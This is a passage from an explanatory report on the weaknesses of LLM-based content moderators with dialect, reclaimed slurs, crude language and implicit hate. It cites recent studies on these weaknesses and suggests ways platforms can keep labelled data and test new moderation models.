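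LLM editing could add to this bias if people polish friendly posts more often than abusive ones. Suppose 100 posts contain a dialect word and 10 of them are abusive. If editing removes the word from 60 of the harmless posts and none of the abusive ones, the abusive share of posts with that word rises from 10% to 25%. A model could then learn a stronger link between the dialect and abuse, even though the number of abusive posts containing the word hasn't changed. Nobody has measured whether people edit this way.

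Reclaimed slurs are harder still. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight LLM-based systems on 300 posts containing a racist, a homophobic or a sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the community's majority, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the anti-Black slur, for which nearly every system scored below zero.

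About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than nearly all the systems. WildGuard, one of the systems tested, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Systems built for moderation did no better or worse as a group than general-purpose LLMs, so broad pretraining alone did not solve the problem. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well behind current ones.

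### Policies that permit crude language

A more tolerant policy may not prevent these errors. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested a rule that permits mild, joking or quoted crude words unless they are severe, repeated or dominant. On 20,000 comments from news sites, GPT-5.2 applied the rule correctly 63% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57%. Both caught over 90% of the real violations, so most of their errors came from flagging harmless comments.

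A second rule covered only the author's harmful intent. Accuracy rose above 90% for both models because few comments broke this rule, but GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of the violations and Gemini only 25%. So the models that were too strict about crude words were also too lenient about hostile intent.

The labels used as correct answers came from GPT-4.1's scores and a set of fixed rules, so some may be wrong. In a check of 200 examples, the majority of five human annotators agreed with 82% of the labels for crude language and 84% of those for intent. Label errors alone are unlikely to explain failures this large.

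Models can also keep applying their defaults when a policy conflicts with them. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two small models to moderate 500 tweets without a policy, then told them to remove only explicit dehumanisation based on characteristics such as race. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 50.9% of its earlier removals and Mistral 7B reversed 73.4%. Some of the remaining removals may have been correct, since 150 tweets carried a hate-speech label. Fine-tuning on examples of the new policy raised Llama's reversal rate to 60.6% but lowered Mistral's to 64.0%, so labelled data did not reliably fix the problem.

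Explaining reclaimed language in the prompt had mixed effects too. In Chance and Chang's tests, adding definitions raised the F1 scores of four systems by 0.11 to 0.27 and lowered those of two others. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved from 0.45 to 0.64, partly because it became more lenient overall. Its average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A platform that added these definitions would flag fewer harmless posts and probably miss more abuse.

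### Abuse without crude words

Implicit hate relies on irony, euphemism, coded terms or an argument that sounds reasonable. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that current models detect explicit hate fairly well but are far worse at detecting implicit hate. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark of polite but hostile arguments on which many systems that detect explicit hate fail. It also cites persistent failures on slang and implicit hate in Southeast Asian languages with little training data.

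Polished hateful text in the training data might help later models with this weakness. But when an LLM replaces a coded term with a neutral phrase, it removes an example of what the term means. The tests of existing moderators can't show which effect is larger.

### Safeguards

Archives from before ChatGPT are the simplest safeguard, and many already exist for moderation, including most of the 36 datasets that Edman and colleagues combined. But they lack newer insults, and labelled examples go out of date quickly, as Longpre and colleagues found on other tasks. An archive therefore works better as a baseline than as a platform's only training data.

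A developer that filters abuse from its general corpus could keep the original posts in a restricted collection for training and testing moderators. Restricting access protects people named in the posts and hinders misuse, but it makes it harder for outside researchers to check the labels. The case for using such a collection is reasonable but indirect, because Wang and colleagues used toxic Reddit posts to improve recognition of toxic language while limiting toxic output, but did not test a deployed moderation system.

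Examples of new slang and coded insults have to come from live platforms. If people label only the posts that a model flags, the abuse it misses never enters the training data, so platforms also need to label a sample of the posts it left up. Random sampling finds missed abuse slowly. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 posts that the new model left up would contain about seven abusive ones, and only one or two would use the coded insult. Platforms can find more by also sampling posts that users report or community moderators suggest. If they record how likely each post was to enter the sample, they can still estimate how common each error is.

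Human annotators should label at least the unclear cases. PersonaHate's automated judges matched the human majority on 87% of 400 checked texts. They matched it on 98.2% of the 281 texts where all three human annotators agreed, which implies a rate of about 61% on the other 119. Members of a community can also disagree about what a platform should do. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the source of Chance and Chang's posts, asked annotators separately whether a slur was reclaimed and whether a moderation system should report the post. Keeping both answers lets a platform change its rules without relabelling everything.

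Finally, a platform should test each new model by dialect and type of abuse before switching to it, and report missed abuse and false alarms separately. Measuring a recall of 80% to within about five percentage points takes roughly 250 abusive examples of each type, more than the 200 coded insults among the 100,000 posts in the invented example. HateCheck, which Edman and colleagues describe, provides small tests for specific kinds of hateful and harmless text. The platform can also change only the group named in a sentence and check whether the score changes. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this can change an LLM's toxicity score markedly, and proposes a second assessment when the scores vary too much.

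A platform needs to use the same tests for each model to tell whether its system has improved. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses how Perspective's closure makes such comparisons harder for researchers. After 2026, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective, which Longpre, Welbl and their colleagues used to filter their corpora. A platform could still compare its old and new moderation systems on a fixed set of human-labelled posts.
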